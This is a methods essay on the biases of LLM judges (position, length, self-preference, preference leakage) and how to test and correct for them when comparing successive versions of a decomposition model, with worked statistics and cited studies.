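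Asking for more careful analysis can help some judges a lot. When Soumik tested Claude Sonnet 4 with a minimal prompt and both orders, 32.8% of comparisons ended in ties. Also asking for scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning reduced ties to 12.5% and raised agreement with human raters from 58.8% to 69.5%, so the extra decisions were often right. GPT-4o's agreement barely changed with the longer prompt, going from 66.5% to 65.7%.

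A better prompt can reduce the number of inconsistent pairs, but the researcher still has to keep those that remain from biasing the comparison toward one version.

### Random order or both orders

One solution is to judge each pair once, with the two lists in random order. The judge's position bias then helps the newer version about as often as it hurts it. Zheng and colleagues note that this can work well on a large scale. The other solution is to judge every pair in both orders, which removes the bias exactly but takes twice as many calls.

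The judge from the example with 200 pairs would give these results on average:

| Plan | Calls | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs, newer version always first | 200 | 66% | 3.3 points |
| 200 pairs, random order | 200 | 57% | 3.5 points |
| 200 pairs, both orders | 400 | 57% | 2.9 points |
| 400 pairs, random order | 400 | 57% | 2.5 points |

Using a fixed order has a fairly small standard error but gives the wrong answer. With 400 calls, judging 400 pairs once each in random order is more precise than judging 200 pairs in both orders, just as new questions were usually more useful than repeated runs on old ones. Judging each pair in both orders is better when more than about half of the pairs are inconsistent.

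When each pair is judged only once, in random order, the researcher can detect a lean toward one position by comparing the pairs in which the newer version came first with those in which it came second. But the researcher can't tell which verdicts would change if the order were reversed, or how many. A sensible plan is to judge about 200 pairs in both orders and, if more questions are available, judge the rest once in random order.

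The same plan can easily include shuffling the criteria and score levels. The five shuffled calls suggested earlier don't divide evenly between two orders, but using three shuffles and judging each in both orders takes six calls and puts each list first three times.

### What to do with inconsistent pairs

Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. Soumik tested this rule against human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. LLMBar consists of adversarial pairs in which one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

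| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The rule improved agreement slightly on MT-Bench, although only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant. On LLMBar, it lowered agreement for every judge. Soumik advises against using it on such material because it discards correct verdicts.

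That advice makes sense for someone who needs a verdict on each pair, but not for someone estimating a win rate. Every LLMBar pair has a better response, so Soumik's scoring counts every tie as an error. Suppose GPT-4o's verdict depended on the order in 22% of the pairs. A single call in random order would get half of these right by luck, while the tie rule would get none, so agreement would fall by 11 points, almost exactly the drop in the table. If each tie counted as half a correct answer, as it does in a win rate, the drop would disappear.

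Counting inconsistent pairs as ties is better than leaving them out, because leaving them out limits the win rate to pairs that were easy for the judge. In the example, the newer version won 84 of the 140 consistent pairs, so leaving out the inconsistent ones would raise its win rate from 57% to 60%.

Counting order-dependent verdicts as ties pulls the win rate towards 50%. A win rate of 51% could come from a judge that consistently prefers the newer version on 102 of 200 pairs and the older one on 98, or from a judge that consistently prefers the newer version on 12, the older one on 8, and changes its verdict with the order on the other 180. The first result is good evidence that the versions are about equal, while the second is mostly evidence that the judge can't tell them apart. Publishing the four counts lets readers distinguish these cases.

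The judge can also declare a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Zheng and colleagues' rule counts the pair as a tie, while averaging the two verdicts would give the winner 0.75. If this happened in 20 of 200 pairs and the newer version was always the winner, its win rate would be 2.5 points higher under averaging. Either rule is reasonable, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

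### Adding up probabilities

Instead of recording a tie when the two verdicts differ, a researcher can add up the probabilities behind them, as in *TrustJudge*.

Zhang and colleagues show why combining the two orders can cancel position bias. Let θ be the judge's preference for A over B and β its lean towards the first position. If the lean shifts every comparison by the same amount, the log-odds of A against B (the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's) are

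2θ + 2β when A comes first, and

2θ − 2β when B comes first.

Adding the two eliminates β, and subtracting them eliminates θ. In the earlier example of adding probabilities, A led B by 0.50 to 0.30 in one order and trailed by 0.35 to 0.45 in the other. If A came first in the order where it led, the log-odds are 0.51 and −0.25, so θ is about 0.06 and β about 0.19, which makes the lean about three times as strong as the preference. Without the lean, and ignoring ties, the judge would choose A over B about 53% of the time. A wins, but the margin is so small that calling the pair a tie would lose very little.

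The same formula shows why presentation order affects similar candidates most. Swapping the lists changes which candidate is more likely to be chosen only when |β| > |θ|, so an order effect too small to reverse the choice between clearly different candidates can still reverse it between similar ones.

This approach needs probabilities that most of the providers in the study by Norman and colleagues don't make available. Reasoning before the verdict can also make the probabilities less informative. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judgements from the two orders and found fewer extreme differences between them when the judge didn't reason step by step. This is probably because a judge that has just written "only the first list asks for both facts" will assign nearly all the probability to "first". The schema in the previous section puts the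 reasoning first, so adding up probabilities would probably change few of its verdicts. For most researchers, using both orders and counting ties as half is simpler and good enough.

### Does the bias matter if it affects only close pairs?

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistency. Judges are usually inconsistent on pairs of similar quality, and mistakes on those pairs do little harm to a ranking.

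Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. Each item has a strength, and if Δ is the difference in strength between two items, the stronger one wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

When Δ is 0.1, the stronger item wins 52.5% of the time, so an upset is almost as likely as the expected result and provides very little information. When Δ is 3, the stronger item wins 95.3% of the time, and an upset is strong evidence that something is wrong. Reversing a verdict changes its log probability by exactly Δ. Errors on close pairs also tend to average out, while errors on distant pairs tend to shift an item's estimated strength in one direction. But common measures such as consistency and agreement with human raters weight all pairs equally.

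Brocai and Becker support this with a simulation in which all the judges agreed with simulated human verdicts on 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they got wrong. Judges whose errors fell mainly on distant pairs produced much worse rankings than those whose errors fell mainly on close pairs.

They then tested six real judges on 200 CLEAR passages and 200 ASAP essays. They used human ratings to measure how far apart two texts were, which avoids the circularity in the study by Shi and colleagues. The table gives the results for CLEAR. Close pairs are the quarter with the smallest difference in human ratings, and distant pairs are the quarter with the largest. The last column is the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one, where 1 is a perfect match.

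| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Close pairs | Distant pairs | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Every judge was more consistent on distant pairs. Gemma 3 4B gave contradictory verdicts on 78% of all pairs, yet its ranking was almost as good as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which did so on only 22%. Gemma 3 12B had the best ranking, although four other judges were more consistent.

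Across the six judges and two collections, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.897 with ranking quality. The correlation was 0.245 for close pairs and 0.559 for all pairs together, and neither was statistically significant. Consistency on distant pairs was the better guide to ranking quality, but with only 12 data points, the correlation of 0.559 for all pairs could easily reflect a real relationship.

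The judges were small models and the texts came from schools, so the figures may differ for strong judges comparing decompositions. Brocai and Becker also say their results don't show that position bias is harmless. Their judges saw every pair in both orders, which turned the biased verdicts into ties. With one fixed order, the errors would not have averaged out.

### Successive versions of one model

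The argument is less reassuring for a RISE-style comparison. A ranking of 200 texts contains many pairs that are far apart, which put most texts roughly in the right place even if the judge is very poor at close pairs. Comparing two versions produces a single win rate, which may be based on few such distant pairs. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more when the systems perform similarly.

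Suppose two versions produce 200 pairs of lists. In 50 pairs the difference is obvious, and the judge prefers the newer version in 30 and the older one in 20, regardless of order. In the other 150 the difference is subtle, and the judge always picks the first list. The newer version's win rate is 90% if its list always comes first and 15% if it always comes second. Judging each pair in both orders gives a win rate of 52.5%.

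The swap has removed the bias, but it can't recover differences the judge missed. If the newer list is better in 90 of the 150 subtle pairs and worse in 60, the true win rate is 60%. The measured 52.5% is correctly above 50% but greatly understates the improvement. With 200 pairs, its 95% interval runs from about 49% to 56%, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that training had no effect.

It is unclear how many pairs are close in this sense, because lists with similar wording can differ a lot in quality. Candidates X and Y differ by one word, but a judge that checks for sufficiency should prefer X in either order. A judge with a vaguer rubric may find the two lists equally good and pick the first. A clearer criterion can therefore make some close pairs easy to judge, which the swap test alone can't do.

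In some pairs, the two outputs will be identical, especially for simple questions. The code can record these as ties without calling the judge, and the researcher should report how many there were. They should count towards the win rate, since the versions performed equally well, but counting them in the judge's consistency would inflate it.

Comparing the last version with the first also helps. Their lists should differ more than those of neighbouring versions, so the judge has more clear cases. This comparison adds only one win rate to the results and directly tests whether the small gains add up to a real improvement.

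## Separating quality from length and authorship

Judging each pair in both orders cancels position bias, but it doesn't remove bias based on a list's length or author, because these stay the same in both orders. If the newer version writes longer lists and the judge favors longer lists, the newer version wins in both orders and the pair counts as consistent.

### How much judges favour longer answers

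In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described length bias, the tendency to prefer a candidate because it is longer or shorter. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), Saito and others found in 2023 that GPT-4 tended to choose the longer of two answers of comparable quality.

A longer answer often contains more of what the user asked for, so choosing it isn't always a mistake. To measure length bias, researchers need to know which answer is better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is right.

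*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve model judges with human raters on 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the humans in 60.2%. GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer more often than the humans by 11.3 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.8. For overall quality, the gap between judges and humans disappeared when the two lengths differed by less than 25%, but it was 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Only one person labelled each pair, so part of the gap may reflect individual taste.

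Soumik tested the bias more directly by having a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
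| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score comes from a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be due to chance. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. So even the judges that favored padding could usually detect missing content.

Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias. On MT-Bench, the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. They limit this conclusion to the one rubric they used, and other evidence also calls for caution. Their judges agreed with the human label on 79% to 85% of the pairs where people had a preference. If those people leaned even slightly towards longer answers, as Mikhailov and colleagues' raters did, an accurate judge's verdicts should also correlate with length. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation was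 only 0.0025, yet it clearly favoured Soumik's padded answers.

Padding seems to matter less when a judge scores one answer at a time. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a few explanatory phrases to answers without changing their meaning. The scores Llama 3.1 8B gave them rose by about 0.16 on average, on a ten-point scale.

### Length-controlled win rates

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known correction for length. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The original win rate was easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when prompted to be concise, and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

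The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression, which converts a sum of terms into a probability:

P(model wins) = logistic(M + L × tanh(d / s) + I).

- M is the model's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline.
- d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and L is how strongly length goes with winning. The tanh function levels off, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the fifth hundred.
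- I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction.

After fitting the formula, they set d to zero, which removes the length term and leaves the other two terms unchanged. They then average the predicted probabilities over all instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

The adjusted win rate is a prediction about answers that don't exist, because nobody rewrites any answers. For example, one version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's. Its win rate was 15.8% before the correction and 30.2% after it. The second figure estimates how often the judge would prefer its answers if length gave neither side an advantage. It doesn't show that the original verdicts were wrong, because some short answers may have lost by leaving out something useful.

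The correction made the test much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. Across 38 models, the correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the requested length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length control needs both long and short answers from every model. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate to equal length.

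The regression can also attribute losses to length when they were caused by a fault that accompanies it. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the formula attributed the losses to shortness. Penalising large values of L reduced this to 12.2%. Something similar could happen by accident with decompositions. If a model gives up early on hard questions, its short lists will lose because they are incomplete, and the correction will discount some of those losses as effects of length.

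### Why lists of sub-questions are different

In a chatbot comparison, the main worry is that the judge rewards extra text. With decompositions, a general preference for longer text can favour the list with more sub-questions, while a criterion that penalises redundancy, such as conciseness, can favour the list with fewer. The stronger effect could vary with the judge, the rubric and the question, so researchers have to measure the net effect with their final prompt. GPT-4o's score was neutral in Soumik's test, but that prompt had no conciseness criterion, so the result doesn't show the net effect when there is one.

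A small difference in the number of sub-questions can also be a large difference in length. Adding one sub-question to a list of two makes it about 50% longer, well outside the range in which Mikhailov and colleagues found no excess preference.

In RISE, the model's reasoning grew longer and then shorter over the training rounds, with an overall downward trend. He et al. interpret this, together with rising accuracy, as a sign that the model was getting better at decomposition. But GPT-4o was scoring conciseness, so newer versions could have won some comparisons because their lists were shorter rather than because their questions were better.

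Brevity alone probably can't explain every win, because the newer version won every comparison even though its reasoning grew longer during part of the training. A judge that always preferred shorter lists, or always preferred longer ones, would have favoured the older version either in the phase when the reasoning was growing or in the phase when it was shrinking. This argument assumes that the number of sub-questions rose and fell with the reported length, and that GPT-4o compared versions from both phases.

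The paper's data do not establish how much brevity contributed, because He and colleagues report neither win rates for lists of equal length nor separate results for each criterion.

### Three checks for the effect of length

The simplest check is to compare win rates within pairs whose two decompositions have the same number of sub-questions. In this invented example, a judge has compared 200 pairs in both orders, with no ties.

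| Newer version's list has | Pairs | Newer version wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer sub-questions | 110 | 77 | 70% |
| The same number | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| More sub-questions | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| All pairs | 200 | 116 | 58% |

The newer version's overall win rate is 58% because its lists are usually shorter and the shorter list usually wins. It has no advantage when the lists are equally long.

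A regression gives the same answer. With only two versions there aren't enough models to estimate how hard each question is, so the formula reduces to

P(newer version wins) = logistic(a + b × tanh(d / s)),

where d is now the difference in the number of sub-questions. The win rate at equal length is logistic(a). If no two lists differ by more than one sub-question, the 70% and 30% in the table are equally far from 50%, so a is 0 and the adjusted win rate is 50%.

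Sixty pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, though. The standard error is 6.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 37% to 63%, which includes 58%. With 600 equal-length pairs, the same result would have an interval of 46% to 54%, but the researcher would need about 2,000 pairs in total to get that many of equal length.

Equal-length pairs may also be unrepresentative. Both versions will often write two sub-questions for a simple question like the one about the films, which leaves little room for improvement. Comparing only questions that need the same number of facts reduces this problem. If the shorter lists win because they leave out useless sub-questions, the 58% reflects a real improvement, though a narrower one than "better decompositions" suggests.

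A second check is to vary the length of a list and see which scores change, as Soumik did with whole answers. The researcher starts with lists that a person has confirmed are complete and contain nothing unnecessary, such as candidate X, which asks for the release year of each film. They then make two altered copies of each list, one with a redundant sub-question added and one with two sub-questions merged.

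| Change to candidate X | Expected effect with the RISE criteria | Expected effect with the revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Add "Who directed *Fire Birds*?" | Conciseness and goal orientation fall | Economy falls |
| Merge into "What are the release years of *The Book of Eli* and *Fire Birds*?" | No criterion clearly falls, and conciseness may rise | Simplicity falls |

Testing the judge requires both adding a useless question to some lists and merging questions in others. A judge that always prefers the shorter list will correctly reject the list with the added question, but it will also prefer the merged list, which no longer breaks the problem down. If adding a useless question raises the sufficiency score, the judge is probably rewarding length. Comparing about 100 lists with each change against the originals, in both orders, would be enough to show a strong preference.

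The third check is to rescore the pairs without the conciseness criterion. If code computes the winner, the researcher can first drop that score from the saved outputs, which requires no new calls. But a list's length may also have affected GPT-4o's other scores, so it is better to delete the criterion from the prompt and run the judge again. In the RISE rubric, the wording about redundant sub-questions must also be removed from the goal orientation criterion, or much of the penalty will remain. The conciseness criterion also covers completeness, so the new prompt should ask about completeness separately.

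If removing the redundancy criterion lowers the newer version's win rate from 58% to 50%, its advantage came mainly from that criterion. If the win rate stays near 58%, the criterion wasn't the main cause, but the judge may still prefer shorter lists for reasons that no criterion mentions. The comparison at equal length can help detect such a preference.

### A judge's own and familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. As with length, bias is hard to separate from quality, since a strong model may rate its own answers higher because they are better.

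To address this, Mikhailov and colleagues measure how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than humans do, then subtract the same excess for six unrelated judges. The subtraction removes preferences that judges generally have but humans don't. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and related model, the remaining excess was between 5.2 and 11.0 points.

Models don't always favour their own answers or those of similarly named models. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. On average, self-preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, which depend most on taste. This suggests that a criterion with a clear test, such as whether the list asks for every needed fact, leaves less room for self-preference.

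Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, found an even wider spread. They had models judge one another's answers and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess. They compared each model's rating of itself with the average rating it got from the other judges. On the Arena-Hard prompts, the differences ranged from −38% for GPT-4o, which underrated itself, to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. On the researchers' own set of 100 prompts, they ranged from −21% to +56%.

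These percentages are hard to interpret because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink all the percentages without changing the predicted results. The signs are more informative, and show that researchers can't assume every judge favors its own outputs.

One proposed explanation for self-preference is that a model's own answers are familiar to it. A model assigns high probability to text like its own, so its own answers have low perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with answers in different languages. Most judges favoured English answers, and they tended to prefer text with lower perplexity, but the correlation between preference and perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Some preference for English remained among pairs of answers with the same difference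 in perplexity, so familiarity, measured this way, explains only part of the preference.

Self-preference is less of a concern in RISE than in a contest between different companies' models, because GPT-4o wrote neither list and both came from versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A general bias for or against Llama's style would affect both lists about equally, unless training moved the newer version's style towards or away from what GPT-4o tends to rate higher.

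### Models trained on the judge's outputs

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

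For each student, let g be its win rate when its own teacher is the judge and h its win rate when the other teacher is. The preference leakage score is the average of

(g − h) / (g + h)

over the two students in a pair. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
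|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures how far two judges differ, so it would be close to zero if GPT-4o and Llama had the same preferences. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore don't prove that the two models were fair.

Leakage was weaker when the judge was a model related to the teacher rather than the teacher itself. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when closely related models judged, and to 2.8% when more distant members of the same families did. When the student's teacher had learned from the judge, the score was still about 20%.

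The score also depended on the training method. It was 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of existing answers and the students learned from those choices. Students that just saw four of the teacher's answers in the prompt showed no leakage.

The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether a text looks familiar won't detect the problem. Much of the effect appears to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. Printing all decompositions in the same plain numbered format is therefore a sensible and easy precaution.

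RISE avoids the most direct form of leakage because each version learns from its own outputs, not GPT-4o's. However, the model's growing agreement with GPT-4o could still help newer versions when GPT-4o is the judge. On 2WikiMultihopQA, their decisions about which steps to keep matched 74.3% of the time in the first round and 80.7% in the fourth. The model may simply have been getting better at spotting bad steps. But those decisions also shape its training data, so it could be learning GPT-4o's preferences along with better judgement.

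The risk would be much greater if a researcher fine-tuned a model on decompositions written by GPT-4o and then used GPT-4o to compare the fine-tuned model's decompositions with the original model's. The scores would combine any improvement in quality with GPT-4o's preference for text like its own.

### When another judge or a panel helps

Using a judge from another model family helps when one candidate is more closely related to the first judge than the other is. In that example, the researcher could replace GPT-4o with a model that had no part in writing the training data. Changing the judge helps less when the candidates are equally related to it, as successive versions of one model usually are, or when most judges share the bias.

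Changing the judge can also change win rates without changing how models rank. In a small test by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked the same five models in the same order. But Mistral Large's win rate against the baseline was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude and 45.5% with Mistral itself. Part of the higher figure under Mistral was general leniency, since Mistral also gave the other models higher win rates. A RISE-style comparison has no ranking, so a shift of this size in win rate could change its conclusion.

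A panel combines several judges, usually by majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same errors. Soumik cites work by Verga and others in which diverse panels improved reliability, but also a later study in which adding perspectives amplified some biases.

The judges in *PRIMEAPE* often made the same mistakes. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another of the five was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. Judges from the same model family agreed barely more often than judges from different families, so using models from different companies didn't guarantee different mistakes. The majority vote of the top five scored 48.9 on a measure of agreement with humans, slightly below the best single judge,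 Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 49.4.

A panel can still be worthwhile when nobody knows which judge is best or when the judges are biased in different directions. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the group's consensus. On their own prompts, the gap between models' ratings of themselves and the other judges' ratings of them narrowed to between −15% and +4%, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. They warn that if most judges prefer long answers, the consensus ratings will also be biased towards long answers.

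When comparing successive versions of one model, it is usually enough to have a second judge from another model family evaluate about 200 pairs. If both judges favour the newer version, a bias specific to one family is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The length checks are still necessary, because both judges can prefer a list just because it is shorter.

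## Testing the judge with planted errors and known answers

Two judges that agree may be making the same mistake. Researchers can learn more from cases where they already know which decomposition is better. They can plant errors in a copy of a good decomposition and check whether the judge picks the original. They can also take questions with known answers, have one fixed model answer the sub-questions in both decompositions, and check whether the one the judge picked leads to the correct answer more often. Both checks need few or no human raters.

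### Damaging a good decomposition

Planting errors is an established way to test judges. In 2024, Doddapaneni and others added known faults to responses to see whether judges detected them, according to *MAWILE* (2026), which presents a toolkit for inspecting model judges. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses a model to rewrite a response so that it clearly violates the rubric but keeps the same topic and structure. A reliable judge should then reverse its decision. The harness also makes changes that should not affect the score, such as paraphrasing the response or changing its layout.

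Each kind of damage to a decomposition should lower its score on a particular criterion. Four of the examples below start from candidate X, which asks for the release years of *The Book of Eli* and *Fire Birds*. X's questions can be answered in either order, so the reversed-order example uses the question about whether the directors of *Jaws* and *Casino Royale* come from the same country.

| Damage | Example | RISE criterion that should fall | Revised criterion that should fall |
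|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Remove the question about *Fire Birds* | Conciseness, which also covers completeness | Sufficiency |
| Wrong attribute | Ask for the production year of *The Book of Eli* | None for certain | Sufficiency |
| Reversed order | Ask where the director of *Jaws* is from before asking who he is | Sequencing | Order |
| Duplicate | Add "When did *Fire Birds* come out?" | Conciseness | Economy |
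| Off-topic question | Add "Who directed *Fire Birds*?" | Conciseness and goal orientation | Economy |

A program can delete, duplicate or reorder sub-questions, or insert an off-topic one from another list. A person or a model has to write wrong attributes, and someone should confirm that each change makes the decomposition worse. Replacing "release year" with "release date", for example, would leave X just as good.

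A reasonable test uses 50 good lists for each kind of damage and compares every damaged list with its original in both orders, which takes 500 calls. The researcher then counts how often the judge prefers the original both times, and how often the score on the intended criterion falls while the other scores stay the same. If the judge catches 45 of the 50 wrong attributes, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%.

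Evaluators should report results separately for each kind of damage, because a preference for short lists helps a judge detect duplicates and off-topic questions but not wrong attributes or reversed order.

The test will probably overstate how well the judge detects mistakes if the planted errors are cruder than the ones models make. Using errors copied from the model's earlier outputs reduces this problem. Including some harmless paraphrases shows whether the judge penalises any change at all.

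Researchers can also keep the list unchanged and reverse the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is not the similarly titled 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, did this with 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. Mistral 7B rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, so the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with responses from Gemma and 32.2% of pairs with responses from Llama. Mistral 7B is a small model and may have reversed some criteria incorrectly, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand.

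For decompositions, a researcher could tell the judge to give the higher economy score to the list with more unnecessary questions. If the list with fewer still gets the higher score, the judge isn't applying the criterion as written.

### Whether the judge found the error

A judge can reject a damaged list for a reason unrelated to the damage. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of mismatch by asking 19 models to compare pairs of responses and give their five main reasons. Another model then counted how many of the human raters' reasons appeared among each model's five.

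OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters, and both models picked the right response. o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini cited a heading in the response that labeled the advertisements as under the limit. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons, though a judge may also have good reasons that the raters didn't mention.

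Training one model as a judge on verdicts alone lowered the share of human reasons it matched from 25% to 21%. Rewarding correct reasons as well as correct verdicts raised that share to 37%.

This check takes much less work with planted errors because the researcher already knows the right reason. For candidate Y, the explanation should mention the production year. A second model can check whether the explanation matches the known reason, and in the study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, two very different models gave almost identical scores on this task. An explanation that names the error doesn't prove that the error caused the verdict. But if the judge often rejects damaged lists without mentioning the damage, its detection rate probably overstates how often it finds the planted errors.

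### Planted errors as ranking examples

Han and Gardent planted errors for a different purpose. They wanted to train decomposition models on datasets with very few human-written examples, so they had small models write the training data and choose the best of it:

1. Four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B) each decompose the same question, after seeing five worked examples.
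2. GPT-4o adds errors to reference decompositions from the dataset. Each type of error has a score, and GPT-4o has to combine errors that add up to a given total. Repeating this with different totals produces versions that range from slightly to badly damaged.
3. The researchers draw sets of these versions from evenly spaced score ranges and put two ranked sets into a prompt as examples.
4. With this prompt, each of the four small models ranks the four candidate lists, which appear in random order.
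5. A single transferable vote combines the rankings and picks one list for the training data.

In a single transferable vote with one winner, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot. Suppose four models rank lists A, B, C and D. Two rank A first, one ranks B first and one ranks C first, and the last two both rank A second. D drops out with no votes. B or C drops out next, and its vote passes to A, which wins with three of the four votes. A model that ranks its own list first can't make it win without support from the others.

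Han and Gardent then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on the chosen lists. They measured the F1 of the final answers when an untrained Llama 3.1 8B answered the sub-questions:

| Model writing the sub-questions | Break, before | Break, after | MuSiQue, before | MuSiQue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.613 | 0.667 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.626 | 0.636 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 0.658 | | 0.638 | |

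The fine-tuned Llama roughly matched GPT-4o, a much larger model. But it was compared with models that had no fine-tuning, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of good ranking from the benefit of training. A test with a panel of four weaker judges gives some idea of how much the ranking matters. On MuSiQue, the lists this panel chose were slightly further from the references, with a graph edit distance of 0.392 against 0.370 for the stronger panel. Using all eight models gave 0.375, so adding weaker judges didn't help.

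The damaged lists served only as examples, so these results don't show how well the small models could rank them. A researcher could easily turn the method into a test by holding some sets back and asking the judge to rank the lists in each one. Unlike a single planted error, a graded set shows whether the judge can tell a bad list from a worse one.

The correct order depends partly on the score someone assigned to each error. For example, whether a missing step is worse than two duplicates is a matter of opinion. The test can avoid this problem by comparing pairs of lists in which the worse list has all the errors of the better one, plus one more.

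### Whether preferred lists lead to correct answers

The second check uses questions with known answers:

1. Collect the pairs of lists that the judge has already compared.
2. Have one fixed model answer the sub-questions in each list and then the main question, with the same settings and source passages for both lists.
3. Set aside the pairs in which both final answers are right or both are wrong.
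4. In the remaining pairs, count how often the judge preferred the list that led to the right answer.

Suppose that in 75 of 300 pairs, exactly one of the two lists succeeds. If the judge prefers the successful list in 48 of those 75, its preference matches the outcome 64% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 75%. That is better than chance, but 75 pairs are too few to tell by how much.

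Han and Gardent made a similar comparison between whole systems. On Break, all four small models ranked Phi's lists lowest, and those lists also led to the worst answers. On MuSiQue, the same was true of Gemma's lists. A random guess at the worst of four systems would be right on both datasets one time in 16, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence. We also learn little from it about whether a judge can compare two lists for the same question.

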